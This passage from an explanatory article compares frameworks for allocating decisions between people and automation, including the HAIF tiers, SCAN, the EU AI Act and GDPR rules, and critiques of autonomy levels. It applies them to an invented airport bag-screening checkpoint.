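- how easily someone can verify the result
- how serious an error would be
- how well the AI has performed this type of task so far

A matrix converts the ratings into one of four tiers. At Tier 1, the AI only assists a person. At Tier 2, it produces the output, and a person reviews all of it before delivery. At Tier 3, people check a sample afterwards, and at Tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, with periodic audits. Teams can also bar AI from a task because the stakes are too high or people need the practice.

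The matrix leads to a similar allocation at checkpoints, although Bara did not design it for them. Stopping a bag is a well-defined task with minor consequences, and a hand search verifies the result. If the machine has an established record, the matrix assigns this decision to Tier 3. Clearing a bag has serious consequences, and verifying it takes more effort because someone has to open a bag that seemed harmless. With the same record, the matrix assigns this decision to Tier 1. The matrix never puts a task with serious consequences above Tier 2, where a person reviews everything. This is close to the limit that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommend for risky decisions.

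HAIF describes how a machine is given more authority in more detail than the 2000 procedure does. Bara recommends at least three successful work cycles before moving from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3 and eight more before Tier 4. A critical error moves the task down a tier immediately, and any team member can trigger the change. Every output has a named human owner, whatever the tier. These rules are intended to counter the pressure to keep delegating more while things seem to be going well.

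These rules would need changes at a checkpoint. A machine that misses ten prohibited items in every 10,000 bags regularly makes critical errors, so it could never be promoted, even though a screener working alone misses twenty. A fairer test would compare the machine's misses with those of the person it assists.

Sampling is also a weak safeguard against rare errors. Bara suggests checking 20% of outputs at Tier 3 until a team has enough data to choose another rate. If the machine cleared the 3,882 safest bags in every 10,000, those bags would contain about 0.2 prohibited items, so a 20% sample would find about one prohibited item for every 250,000 bags screened. The matrix rates how serious an error would be but not how likely it is, so it treats these bags like any others.

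The matrix also has gaps. For instance, it has no row for a well-defined, easily verified task on which the AI's record is still "emerging". Bara describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates and leaves field tests to future work, so there is no evidence yet that teams make fewer mistakes when they use HAIF to organise delegation.

*SCAN* (Tsim and Gutoreva, 2026) starts from what the individual knows, distinguishing tasks that a person could do and check alone, tasks the person knows something about but not enough, tasks beyond the person's knowledge, and tasks that need another human's judgment. An experienced screener can check a frame around an unusual explosive, while a trainee who has never seen one can only trust it. HAIF would put both cases in the same tier if the team as a whole could verify the result. SCAN is meant mainly to help people keep learning, and it offers no method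 for weighing the consequences of an error.

### Legal limits in the European Union

The law can restrict an allocation that makes economic sense. The EU's AI Act places extensive duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for certain listed uses, such as selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 6 exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. The system must also do at least one of the following:

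- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

The Act's preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow procedural task, and translating documents as an example of preparation. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate them. Software that sorts job applications into folders by language could therefore qualify, but software that scores the applicants could not, even if a manager makes every final choice.

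The exemption would not help the invented airport, because screening bags is not one of the listed uses. Aviation security equipment has its own EU legislation, and the AI Act requires regulators to take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write technical rules for that equipment.

One of those requirements is human oversight. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These people must also be able to stay aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision in advance. A system at level 6 or 7 on the ten-level scale could comply if someone can really intervene, but one at level 10 could not. For systems that identify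 people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

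Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, since the bank could not explain how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have to.

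In the four-stage model, a credit score is clearly analysis. Under the ruling, the score's legal status depends on what people do with it. An organisation that wants a score to count as advice would presumably have to show that its staff often reach a different conclusion. A job rejection or a refused loan can change someone's life, but a bag search of a few minutes probably affects the traveller too little for Article 22 to apply.

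### Objections to levels as a design tool

Some engineers and researchers reject the idea of choosing a level of autonomy. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed many military studies of such levels. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), concludes that the levels do little to help designers and can do harm, and urges the Pentagon to stop using them.

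The task force mainly objects that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. Military planners had turned the levels into roadmaps, treating each one as a milestone toward a better machine. They also tended to assign one level to a whole vehicle for a whole mission, although a vehicle performs many functions at once and each may need a different division of work. The task force blames this approach for brittle designs that needed extra staff to compensate.

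Its alternative examines what each rank of user needs from a design, how the work changes over a mission, and which trade-offs the design makes. At an airport checkpoint, the users would include the supervisor who manages several lanes as well as the screener. One trade-off is between the best performance in expected conditions and resilience in unexpected ones. Software that excels at finding ordinary knives might fail on a new kind of plastic weapon, so the airport should ask who would notice if it did.

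The task force based its criticism of levels on its review and on the programmes it had seen, not on a comparison of designs made with and without levels. The criticism applies most strongly to using a single level for an entire system. The 2000 procedure sets a separate level for each stage, and the checkpoint allocation also has different levels for "stop" and "clear".

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that a level describes a design but does not help produce one, so the designer can only build and test one design after another and compare them. This objection also applies to separate levels. They also point out that Sheridan and Verplank's original table concerned a single elementary decision, and that later researchers extended it to whole systems and teams.

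Johnson and colleagues propose analysing **interdependence**, meaning what each party needs from the other. Some needs are strict, such as an approval without which the machine cannot act. Others are optional but useful, such as a warning that a job is running late. They list what the person and the computer each do, then add what each depends on the other for. The table applies their method to the checkpoint.

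| Person's work | What the person needs from the machine | Machine's work | What the machine needs from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener searches the image | Frames, and a warning if a region is too dense to analyse | Looks for suspicious shapes | Reports of misplaced frames |
| Screener judges the bag | Notice of a conflicting estimate, with the reason | Compares its estimate with the answer | An answer that the estimate has not influenced |
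| Screener releases the bag | Confirmation of which bag will move | Runs the conveyor | Approval |
| Officer opens a stopped bag | The place where the suspicious shape appeared | Records the result | The contents of the bag, to check its estimates |

The stage-by-stage allocation had overlooked some of these needs. An officer who does not know where the frame was may search the wrong pocket, and choosing a level would not have led a designer to send the frame to the search table. Designers can also use the analysis to predict the drawbacks of a change. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a computer that used to list options now selects one without waiting for a request, so the person loses a chance to direct it and no longer sees the options it rejected.

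Bradshaw and colleagues repeat most of these criticisms in support of the Defense Science Board, but three of the four also worked on the 2011 paper, so this is not independent confirmation. They add a distinction between a machine's **self-sufficiency**, its ability to do a job without help, and its **self-directedness**, its freedom from outside control. Engineers let NASA's early Mars rovers do less by themselves than the rovers were able to, because a mistake would have been so expensive. The opposite mismatch, a machine with more freedom than ability, is more dangerous, and a single level of autonomy cannot show either mismatch.

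Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so more of one need not mean less of the other, and he argues that designers should usually aim for a high degree of both. Surgical robots, for example, use sophisticated automation to let surgeons make more precise incisions. He also warns against too much human control and recommends interlocks that prevent disastrous mistakes, like those that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the aircraft is on the ground. A conveyor that cannot release a bag before its image has appeared on the screen would be a similar safeguard.

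The separation works well for a whole system. An airport can automate most of the image analysis and still let screeners enlarge any region, call back a bag or report a bad frame. The separation works less well for a single decision, because the bag either needs the screener's approval to move or it does not. A scale of authority still describes that choice.

Shneiderman also disagrees with Johnson and colleagues' goal of making machines better team players. He argues that computers are not teammates and that treating them as such obscures human responsibility. In practice, the two approaches lead to many of the same features, including displays of the machine's reasons and easy ways for people to intervene.

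### The defenders' replies

In his textbook, Sheridan accepts that the 1978 levels provide no guidance for design and explains that he and Verplank never intended them to. They wanted to counter the belief that a system is either automated or not. This answers the criticism that the scale failed at its purpose, but it does not defend the 2000 procedure, whose levels are meant to guide design.

The main exchange took place in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber, who had helped create one of the best-known taxonomies, questioned how useful such frameworks are to designers. He wanted each level to include a description of how people respond to it, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong, so that designers could foresee the consequences of choosing it.

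Wickens (2017) replies in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of these concerns. He simplifies it by combining stages and levels into one degree of automation. According to Kaber's later summary, Wickens also accepted that the model needs more detail to explain why people's responses sometimes change abruptly from one level to the next. His defence depends on the evidence for the lumberjack effect, which is much stronger for the benefits of automation than for its drawbacks.

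Endsley also defends levels, but as one design choice among several. Her model of how people oversee autonomous systems includes the level of automation, the interface, and other features that affect whether operators stay engaged and notice problems. On this view, two checkpoints could use the same level and get different results because only one displays the machine's reasons. The critics could accept much of this, since they object mainly to treating the level as the central decision.

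Jamieson and Skraaning are still not convinced that the frameworks are useful for designing highly automated systems. None of the replies is based on a trial comparing design teams that used levels with teams that did not, so the disagreement is partly about what a framework should be expected to do.

Kaber's 2019 review recommends using levels at the concept stage, to identify feasible ways of splitting the work and project their effects. It suggests using Johnson and colleagues' approach at the detailed design stage, when designers know what each party can do, and again when they test prototypes. At the checkpoint, the levels showed that "stop" and "clear" call for different authority, and the interdependence analysis then identified what the officer at the search table needs to know.
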